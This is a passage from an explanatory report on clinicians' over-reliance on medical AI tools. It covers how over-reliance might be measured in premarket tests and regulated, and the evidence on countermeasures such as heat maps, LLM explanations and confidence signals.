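Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many patients over-reliance injures. The FDA's incident reports can't supply one, as the earlier figures showed, and researchers seldom measure the outcomes needed to produce one. In the review by Strong and colleagues, four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions defined success by what happened to patients. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and the colonoscopy trials Sánchez reviews did not measure how many people later developed bowel cancer.

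One of the few figures on how over-reliance affects treatment comes from a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The study, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, looked at cases in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Both kinds of drug can have serious side effects. Accepted errors can therefore reach patients, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the clinicians would have made the same diagnosis without the software.

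Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the US company Epic before researchers outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers did so, across more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The evaluation did not measure how staff responded to the model, so it cannot show how many patients over-reliance put at risk. The number could be large if staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe, or small if they had learned to ignore the model because so many of its alerts were false.

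Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These claims are only allegations, and a handful of them provide little evidence of how often AI contributes to harm.

The lack of documented injuries may partly reflect how researchers design studies. Sánchez notes that trials usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect harm. Another explanation could be that over-reliance does little damage because today's tools are rarely wrong on cases clinicians would have got right. Current evidence can't distinguish well between these explanations, except in Swedish breast screening, where a large trial looked for missed cancers and did not find an increase.

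### Whether better tools make the problem smaller

Clinicians may check a tool's output less as the tool becomes more accurate, as with the updated polyp detector discussed earlier. Dratsch and co-authors evidently expected correct answers to build trust, since they began their experiment with ten of them. None of the experiments described here measured how the share of a tool's errors that clinicians accept changes as the tool improves.

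Over-reliance can only spoil decisions that the tool gets wrong and clinicians alone would have got right. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, clinicians alone would have got 60 of those right, and with the tool they still get 30 right. Over-reliance then spoils 30 decisions. If a new version is wrong in only 20 cases, and clinicians alone would have got 12 of those right, over-reliance can't spoil more than 12 decisions, even if clinicians stop checking entirely. But if the new version is wrong in 60 cases, clinicians alone might have got 36 of those right, and if they stopped checking, over-reliance would spoil all 36, six more than before.

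If clinicians already catch half of the tool's errors that they would spot unaided, halving its error rate guarantees that over-reliance will not spoil more decisions in total, even if they stop catching any. This assumes that the remaining errors are no easier for an unaided clinician to spot, which may not be true. A tool could improve mainly on subtle cases and still make occasional mistakes that any attentive clinician would notice. It may also lose accuracy in a new hospital, as happened at Hospital B.

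For the most accurate tools, under-reliance may become the larger problem. In Goh's trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override algorithms even after being told that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, a clinician who accepts every answer makes two errors, while one who replaces one in ten of its correct answers with a wrong one makes almost ten.

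## Whether over-reliance can be measured before approval

A developer can measure over-reliance before selling a tool by counting how often clinicians in a test abandon a right answer for the tool's wrong one. The count is precise only if the test contains many wrong outputs, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. A good test is therefore more reliable for showing which of two screen designs causes less over-reliance than for predicting how many patients at a particular hospital will die because of it.

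### Two rates

The over-reliance rate is the share of cases that clinicians get wrong when using the tool, out of those they got right alone and the tool got wrong. The under-reliance rate is the share they still get wrong when using the tool, out of those they got wrong alone and the tool got right.

In the earlier invented test of the X-ray program, 40 of the 240 drafts were wrong. The radiologist read 30 of those 40 X-rays correctly alone but only 18 with the drafts, an over-reliance rate of 40%. On the 200 X-rays with correct drafts, the radiologist misread 30 alone and still misread 10 with the drafts, an under-reliance rate of 33%.

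A regulator needs both the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate because a company can easily lower one by raising the other. A radiologist who never opens the AI's drafts has an over-reliance rate of zero and an under-reliance rate of 100%, while one who signs every draft unread has the reverse.

These rates are close relatives of a published framework. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compare a person's decision before seeing the advice with the decision afterwards. They calculate two proportions, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

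- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ (right answers kept + right answers given up for wrong advice)
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong answers corrected by right advice ÷ (wrong answers corrected + wrong answers kept despite right advice)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often clinicians who were initially right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often clinicians who were initially wrong switch to the AI's advice when it is right. The over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR, and the under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR. For the X-ray program, RSR is 60% and RAIR is 67%, so the over-reliance rate is 40% and the under-reliance rate is 33%.

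Researchers do not agree on these definitions, so the same event can have quite different names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used an older definition that ignores what the person thought before seeing the advice, ten used the Schemmer framework, and two used a framework by Cabitza and co-authors about how far technology dominates its user.

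| Clinician alone | Tool | Final decision | Older definition | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
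| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

The older definition would put the radiologist's over-reliance rate at 22 out of 40, or 55%, because it includes ten X-rays the radiologist would have misread anyway. A regulator that asked companies for "the over-reliance rate" without giving a formula would get figures it could not compare.

The over-reliance rate also doesn't measure how often clinicians have the chance to over-rely on the tool. In the earlier hospital example, some patients were missed by the tool but would have been found by clinicians working without it. Clinicians overlooked 5 of these 6 patients at Hospital A and 20 of 24 at Hospital B. The rate is 83% at both hospitals, but Hospital B misses four times as many patients this way. A developer can run a test to estimate how often clinicians over-rely on the tool when they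 have the chance, but the number of chances depends on how often the tool fails on each hospital's patients.

### Trusting too much, or trusting the wrong outputs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that counts like these do not distinguish between two mistakes. People may follow a tool too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

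One way to measure over-reliance is to look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. This is compared with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable each source is, and always makes the choice with the best expected outcome. Someone over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal one, and under-relies if it is lower.

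The X-ray program can illustrate this if each X-ray is either normal or abnormal. The radiologist and the draft disagree on 60 X-rays, and each is right on 30. Suppose the draft is right on 24 of the 36 disagreements about lungs but only 6 of the 24 about bones. An ideal user would follow the draft on every lung disagreement and ignore it on every bone disagreement. This user would have a reliance level of 36 out of 60, or 60%, and would settle 42 disagreements correctly.

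The actual radiologist follows 20 correct drafts and 12 incorrect ones, a reliance level of 53%. By this definition the radiologist slightly under-relies, even though incorrect drafts caused 12 misreadings.

| How disagreements are settled | Reliance level | X-rays read correctly, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the radiologist, or always the draft | 0% or 100% | 200 |
| The actual radiologist | 53% | 208 |
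| An ideal user held to the radiologist's reliance level | 53% | 210.7 |
| An ideal user | 60% | 212 |

The radiologist falls four X-rays short of the ideal. About 1.3 of those come from following too few drafts, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 2.7 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the wrong drafts. A general warning to be careful would probably make this radiologist worse. Knowing that the program is weak on bones would help more.

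Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and found sources of lost performance that the original researchers had not identified. But the method is harder to write into a rule than a simple over-reliance rate, which an inspector can check against the raw data. To use the method, someone has to decide what an ideal user could have known and how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm, and two companies could reasonably decide differently. A company could report the simple rates to the regulator and use the method to work out what to fix.

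### Fifteen people and a wrong dose

The human factors validation test is the cheaper of the two main instruments. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. That figure appears to stand. Research Collective, a human factors firm, does not include the number of participants in its list of what the agency changed in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's core expectations as unchanged. If diabetes specialists and family doctors would use Advisor Pro differently, its maker would need at least 15 of each.

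A test with 15 physicians is enough to discover a common problem. If 10% of physicians would approve a certain wrong dose, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 79%. If 30% would approve it, the chance is over 99%. But as the earlier example with three approvals showed, a test this small does not measure the rate precisely. Even if none of the 15 approves the dose, a rate of 20% remains plausible.

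The FDA based its minimum number of test participants partly on an experiment by Faulkner with 60 users of one piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and no group found less than 90%. The agency cautions that detecting subtle problems takes more people. Even a larger test can't detect over-reliance, however, if every output that participants see is correct.

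The FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, with no numerical limit. A rule that limited physicians to approving at most 20% of wrong doses would therefore need a different kind of test or many more participants.

The test is well suited to finding the causes of over-reliance. Investigators interview participants after all the scenarios are finished, so the questions cannot alert anyone to the next wrong dose. They might learn that one physician did not know the software ignores other drugs, while another assumed that a nurse had already checked. They also record close calls, in which someone begins to make a mistake and recovers. The FDA does not accept "think aloud" sessions at this stage because people do not normally narrate their work. This rule is especially sensible for over-reliance, since a physician who has to explain each approval will probably think harder about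 it.

The 2016 guidance includes an example of under-reliance, in which a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. The proposed remedies include making false alarms rarer and covering the issue in training. The same analysis would work for over-reliance, such as when a physician accepts a wrong dose because the previous fifty were right.

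### Reading the same cases twice

A reader study can estimate rates because each clinician judges many cases and the investigators know what that clinician decided without the tool. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes two common designs for such studies of software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images.

In a sequential design, the radiologist reads an image alone, records an answer, then immediately sees the tool's output and may revise the answer. In a crossover design, the radiologist reads half the cases with the tool and half without it, then rereads each case in the other condition in a later session. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions.

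When readers see the AI's score can change a test's result. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, had three radiologists judge 500 breast ultrasound cases alone and then again after seeing an AI's score. At least four weeks later, the same radiologists judged 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start. The researchers measured how well each radiologist separated cancers from harmless lumps, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 alone, 0.78 when the radiologists saw the score after their first judgment, and 0.82 when they saw it from the start. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and it was significant for all three radiologists.

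Barinov and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias made the radiologists resist advice that contradicted an answer they had already committed to. All three did the sequential readings first, so practice may explain some of the difference. But if confirmation bias is a cause, radiologists in a sequential study would also resist wrong advice, and the study would understate over-reliance on a product that shows its answer immediately.

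Earlier researchers had found that the two designs gave similar results for detection software. Barinov and colleagues think this is because radiologists add the tool's marks to their own. That may be true of average performance, but a sequential design is poorly suited to finding omission errors. Radiologists search the whole image before any marks appear, so an absence of marks cannot make them search less carefully. They could make an omission error only by crossing out a finding they had already recorded.

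The FDA warns of another distortion in sequential studies, where readers may be less thorough on the unaided reading because they know help is coming. This makes the tool look better than it is. It would also hide over-reliance, because fewer cases would count as ones the clinician got right alone. The agency suggests having readers judge some randomly chosen cases only once, without the tool, and telling them which cases these were only after they have answered.

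Crossover studies avoid these problems but must account for the fact that a radiologist can read the same case differently on different occasions. Barinov and colleagues had radiologists re-read 50 cases without the AI after the gap. On a scale where 1 means a reader ranked the cases identically both times, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.60.

This inconsistency can look like over-reliance. Suppose a tool gets 100 cases wrong, and a radiologist reading alone gets 70 of them right. On a second unaided reading, the radiologist might again get 70 right, but with ten earlier right answers now wrong and ten earlier wrong answers now right. A case-by-case count would give an over-reliance rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%, even though the radiologist never used the tool.

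Investigators can correct for this by counting right answers only on the cases the tool got wrong. They subtract the number with the tool from the number without it, then divide by the number without it. In the example this gives zero, which is correct. For the X-ray program it gives (30 − 18)/30, which is still 40%. The corrected figure doesn't show which decisions the tool spoiled, so investigators still need the individual cases to learn why it happened.

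Published studies don't always use the safeguards. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read all 180 chest X-rays with marks first, then without marks at least two weeks later. Anything they remembered or learned would have helped the unaided readings and exaggerated any harm from the marks. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every image without marks first in each session, and the researchers did not adjust for repeated exposure. Such compromises may be acceptable in exploratory research, but a company could use them to shift a result in its favour.

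### Ten wrong outputs

The biggest practical difficulty is that good tools are rarely wrong. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, a test with 200 cases contains only 10 wrong outputs, and 20 readers produce 200 readings of wrong outputs. If every reader would get those cases right without the tool and the true over-reliance rate is 30%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about ±6 percentage points.

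That margin is too narrow because the readings are not independent. If one wrong draft is very persuasive, most of the 20 readers will accept it. When *m* readers see each wrong output and their responses have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 readers, a correlation of about 0.1 triples the variance and widens the margin to ±11 points, so the true rate could be from 19% to 41%.

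Adding readers does little to narrow the margin of error, so the test needs more wrong outputs. With the same correlation and only ten wrong outputs, even an unlimited number of radiologists would leave a margin of about ±9 points, because they would all be responding to the same ten mistakes.

| Design, with 20 readers | Readings of wrong outputs | Margin if independent | Margin with correlation |
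|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong outputs, seen by everyone | 200 | ±6 | ±11 |
| 40 wrong outputs, seen by everyone | 800 | ±3 | ±5.5 |
| 40 wrong outputs, each reader sees 10 | 200 | ±6 | ±8 |

Readers will also get some of these cases wrong without the tool, and the calculation excludes those. If they get 70% right, every margin in the table grows by roughly a fifth.

The company can find 40 wrong outputs fairly easily by running the tool on 800 cases with known answers before any clinician takes part, but showing them to clinicians is harder. If the company keeps the error rate at 5%, each radiologist has to read all 800 cases. At the earlier invented rate of $300 an hour and two minutes a reading, having 20 radiologists read each case twice would cost $320,000, compared with $80,000 for 200 cases. If the company instead mixes the 40 errors with 160 right outputs, the tool is wrong one time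 in five, and radiologists who notice will start to check everything. The estimate would then be more precise, but it would come from clinicians who had learned to distrust the tool.

The last row of the table shows a compromise in which the company divides the radiologists into four groups of five. Each group sees the same 190 right outputs and a different ten of the 40 wrong ones. Every radiologist still reads 200 cases, 5% of them with wrong outputs, but the margin falls from ±11 to ±8 points with almost no extra reading time. The FDA notes that having every radiologist read every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it accepts other designs.

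Existing studies of automation bias are often small. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports 360 readings, but they came from nine readers and only 20 scans. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, includes additional analyses that adjust for this kind of clustering. Regulators should require such analyses.

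Deliberately adding wrong outputs also conflicts with current advice. The FDA lets companies include extra diseased patients and unusually difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. This advice suits a study meant to show that the software helps, because a company could otherwise fill it with cases the software got right. A study of over-reliance has to choose cases by performance, so a company should report that part separately or reweight the results. For example, in the X-ray test, where one draft in six was wrong, the drafts raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. They raised it by 10 points when right and lowered it by 30 when wrong, so reweighting to a 5% error rate gives an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30, or 8 points.

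Reweighting assumes that radiologists would respond to each draft the same way at either error rate. FDA scientists have studied a related problem, how the proportion of diseased patients in a laboratory study affects readers, and the agency cites a 2019 paper on it by Gallas and co-authors. Readers who realise that disease is unusually common in the test may change how they read, a distortion called context bias. They probably also change how they read when they realise that the software makes unusually many errors.

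The agency's other research is related to over-reliance but does not directly address it. The FDA's page *Regulatory Evaluation of New Artificial Intelligence (AI) Uses* lists projects to assess AI that detects lesions in endoscopy video, evaluate language models that write radiology reports, and validate QuCAD, software that estimates how much waiting time a triage tool saves. A study of whether radiologists read scans less carefully when a triage tool does not flag them would complement the QuCAD project.

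Errors in the reference diagnoses matter more in a test of over-reliance than in an ordinary accuracy study. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the reference diagnosis is wrong in 1%, and the errors are unrelated, about one in six of the tool's apparent errors is really an error in the reference diagnosis. Clinicians who agreed with the tool in those cases would be counted as over-relying on it even though they were right. The company should therefore have experts re-examine every apparent tool error before showing the case to the clinicians being tested. The FDA already recommends that the clinicians who establish the reference diagnoses not be among those tested.

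### How test conditions change behaviour

The FDA recognises that clinicians may read differently when their answers do not affect a patient's care, but it does not say in which direction. Researchers cannot assume this difference cancels out the effect of being watched.

Volunteers with unlimited time have less reason to accept a draft unread, so an unhurried test will tend to understate over-reliance. Investigators can set a realistic pace and add interruptions, and the FDA's human factors guidance recommends simulating distractions and multitasking if they could affect use. Investigators cannot easily simulate months of use of the same software. Dratsch's mammography experiment opened with ten correct suggestions, which is much less experience than a clinician would gain in a year. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments treat reliance as fixed and that few follow how it develops.

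Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or other novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. The formulas apply equally well to physicians, but most of the evidence about how to run these tests comes from people with no professional stake in the answer.

A test also assumes that clinicians will use the product as its maker intends. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their worklist which mammograms the AI considered normal. Some read all of those in the AI software, which offered a tab for going through them quickly, and then switched to different software for the rest. A standard reader study mixes the cases in random order, so it would not show how reading sixty "normal" mammograms in a row affects a radiologist's attention. A company that offers such a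 tab could test it by hiding a few cancers the AI missed in a long run of normal results.

Researchers could check premarket testing directly by measuring the same clinicians' over-reliance on the same tool in a simulation and then at work. None of the studies described here did this, so nobody knows whether a rate of 30% in a test means 15% or 60% on a ward. If physicians in a test approve 30% of wrong doses with one screen and 15% with another, the ranking of the two screens is likely to be more dependable than either figure, because the same artificial conditions affected both.

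A small study in real care before approval would narrow the gap. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and co-authors published in 2022, covers early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, the stage between laboratory tests and large trials. Researchers who follow it should report how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its recommendations, along with errors, usability and how users' performance changed with experience.

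The items reported under DECIDE-AI would give a regulator much more information than an accuracy figure. But agreement figures have the same limits as the override rates discussed earlier, and DECIDE-AI covers only what researchers report, not what they must test. Early studies are also small. If a tool errs in 5% of cases, it makes 15 mistakes in a study of 300 patients, and clinicians working alone might have avoided nine of them. Those nine cases are more useful for learning how over-reliance happens than for estimating how often it happens.

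### Free text and changing answers

The calculations so far assume that each output is either right or wrong. But a language model's answer may contain eight statements, seven of them right, and a physician may accept the diagnosis and ignore the bad advice about dosage. Raees and Papangelis also describe work by Morrison and co-authors on cases in which an AI's conclusion is right but its explanation is wrong, or the other way round. A physician might follow a wrong conclusion because the reasoning was sound for a different patient.

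One solution is to score each clinically important statement separately and calculate an over-reliance rate for those that could seriously harm a patient. Investigators would have to choose these statements before the test, because otherwise they could pick the ones that give the best result.

The conversation is harder to standardise. Two physicians who ask about the same patient in different words may get different answers, one right and one wrong. If investigators show everyone the same recorded answer, they can compare responses, but the physicians can't ask a follow-up question that might expose a mistake. If physicians use the live system, experts must grade every conversation, and the system may make too few errors to analyse. A company could reasonably do both, using recorded answers to estimate the rate of over-reliance and live sessions to see whether follow-up questions raise or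 lower it.

No company can test every answer its tool might give. Davis, Forton and Henry (2026), in *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar*, suggest testing representative examples from each category of output, as engineers do with alarms. For a medication assistant, the categories might include a wrong dose, a missed interaction and a confident answer to a question outside the product's scope. They also advise companies to consider how outputs might change as the model develops, and to revisit the question after launch. The comparison with alarms has limits. An alarm means the same thing every time it sounds, but two wrong doses can differ greatly in how believable they are, so testing several examples per category would be safer than testing one.

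### Possible pass marks

The FDA's human factors guidance already contains a pass mark of sorts. A validation test should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and could be eliminated or reduced by changing the interface. The agency gives the example of people who read the warning to disinfect their skin before a blood glucose test but skip the step because "that's just not how I do it". It accepts the remaining risk because a further change would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection.

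A company could make the same argument about physicians who approve wrong doses. To make it honestly, the company would have to try at least one alternative screen and show that it did not help. Otherwise, a company could meet the standard just by failing to think of alternatives.

A numerical pass mark would be stricter. The most intuitive one would require clinicians to do no worse with the tool than without it on the cases the tool gets wrong. This amounts to an over-reliance rate of zero, which few useful tools could achieve. The X-ray program improves performance overall but fails this test by 12 X-rays out of 40. The easiest way to pass would be to make a tool that clinicians ignore, so a regulator would also need a limit on under-reliance.

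A ceiling above zero, such as 20%, is more realistic, but the company would have to show that the true rate is below it, not just the measured one. If the measured rate is 15%, a test with 20 readers and 10 wrong outputs gives an upper limit for the true rate of about 24%, under the correlation assumed earlier, so the tool fails. With 40 wrong outputs, the upper limit drops to about 19% and the tool passes.

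Any ceiling on the over-reliance rate is also somewhat arbitrary. A rate of 40% may be tolerable in a tool that makes one harmless mistake in a thousand cases, while 10% may be far too high if the mistakes are fatal.

A better pass mark might combine over-reliance with the tool's benefits by measuring how far the tool's error rate could rise before it did harm. As shown earlier, clinicians do better with a tool as long as its error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the accuracy they gain when it is right and *h* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. For the X-ray program, *g* is 10 points and *h* is 30, so the limit is 25%. If the program errs in 5% of cases, its error rate could rise fivefold before radiologists would do better without it.

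A second program might have the same 5% error rate and 30-point loss as the X-ray program, but a gain of only 2 points. It would do more harm than good above an error rate of about 6%, which a slightly unusual group of patients could produce. A regulator might require every tool to remain beneficial at three times its tested error rate. The X-ray program would pass and the second program would fail, although their wrong outputs mislead radiologists equally. This rule accounts for cases like Hospital B without requiring that clinicians never be misled.

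The rule is too strict if clinicians become more sceptical as a tool gets worse, though they may not notice the decline. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tool is wrong far more often. A simple count of right and wrong decisions gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan, so the regulator would have to weight errors by their consequences, as Guo and colleagues do.

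Companies could manipulate any of these pass marks by choosing which cases to include. Adding many obvious errors would make readers suspicious, lower the measured over-reliance rate and narrow the margin of error. A regulator that sets a numerical limit should therefore also specify what share of the outputs readers see are wrong, and require the company to draw those errors at random from the tool's real mistakes.

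## Whether countermeasures work

Researchers have tested several ways of reducing over-reliance, and none has worked reliably across tools. The most promising recent result came from showing a coloured confidence signal beside a language model's answers. Heat maps, a common form of explanation in imaging tools, did not restore accuracy in a trial with 457 clinicians. Hiding wrong outputs helped in another trial, but clinicians then left more patients untreated.

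### How device engineers rank safety measures

ISO 14971 and the EU's device regulation both put safe design first, protective measures second and safety information last. This order favours measures that depend as little as possible on the user. A connector that fits only the right tube works even when the nurse is exhausted. An alarm works only if somebody responds to it, and a warning in a manual works only if the user has read it and remembers it at the right moment.

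Neither text ranks countermeasures to over-reliance by name, so the placings below are a matter of judgement.

| Countermeasure | Rank | What the clinician still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding an output when the tool is unsure | Design change | Decide the case unaided |
| Hiding the output until the clinician has recorded a decision | Design change | Make a real decision first, not a token entry |
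| Confidence signal that changes from case to case | Protective measure | Notice the signal and check more carefully |
| Explanation or heat map | Safety information | Judge whether the reasoning is sound |
| User training | Safety information | Apply it months later under pressure |
| Warning or label | Safety information | Read it and act on it |

How a countermeasure is implemented can change its rank. Telling radiologists in the manual to form an opinion first is only safety information unless the software enforces it. A confidence score in small grey print is also closer to a label than to an alarm.

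### Warnings and training

Warnings are supposed to make clinicians check a tool's output. The binding US rule for polyp detectors relies partly on a warning, but none of the trials described here compared the same tool with and without a printed one. A general warning could also make clinicians reject good advice, as in the earlier example of stern warnings at Hospital A.

Training should teach clinicians when a tool fails and how to check it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, altered recommendations still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. But both study groups took the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. At the hypothetical rate of $300 an hour used earlier, the course would cost $6,000 of each physician's time.

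### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

Explanations are meant to let clinicians see when a tool's reasoning is wrong. The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the survey of hospital clinicians in 13 US states mentioned earlier. Its 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure.

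Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray to show which areas had most influenced the prediction.

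The biased models' heat maps should have made clinicians suspicious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one heat map that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
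|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat but are very unlikely to have recovered all 11 points.

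This result mattered in 2023 because regulators were asking developers to make a model's logic visible for clinicians to review. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A hospital physician may not know that a bright patch over the spine means the model is responding to age.

Later work on images has not changed this conclusion much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

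Research outside medicine suggests a possible reason. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A heat map rarely meets that condition, because a radiologist still has to read the X-ray to tell whether the highlighted shadow is a tumour.

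### Explanations from language models

A language model can produce a written explanation of its answer, which a physician can compare with the patient's record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

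| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 13 (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. Their figures support this benefit over the ranked list but not over the single diagnosis, since radiologists shown the reasoning and those shown the single diagnosis followed wrong answers about equally often. Much of the advantage over the single diagnosis may have come from better model answers and from radiologists accepting more of the correct ones.

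The evidence on that advantage is mixed. It remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, although this also removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered. The rates for wrong answers are based on only four to seven cases per format.

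The result for the ranked list is more surprising, because the FDA suggested in 2022 that a list is safer than a single answer. In this trial the list was much worse, even though it included the right diagnosis lower down in three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities.

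A trial of treatment decisions also found no benefit from offering options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The cases were hard, and the AI often performed poorly on them. Physicians saw a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three to avoid. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to make physicians think for themselves.

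| Format | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, although no format differed significantly from working unaided. Those shown a single recommendation chose that plan about 19 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But they often changed poor advice to a similar plan, such as one with a slightly different amount of fluid, and these changed plans were frequently better.

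When a list of treatments to avoid wrongly included good ones, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Advice about what not to do can also cause over-reliance.

Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these features made outputs easier to interpret or improved accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven must have reported both.

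### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is meant to direct the clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The best recent test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the Pakistani group that ran the trial of altered recommendations. The group gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation.

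Three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. All the physicians had already completed at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the signals evidently gave a benefit beyond that of the training.

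The headline score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether an orange or red light made physicians reject good advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for the three models to detect. In a real product, the errors come from a model, and other models trained on similar material may make the same ones. A green light on such an error could make over-reliance worse.

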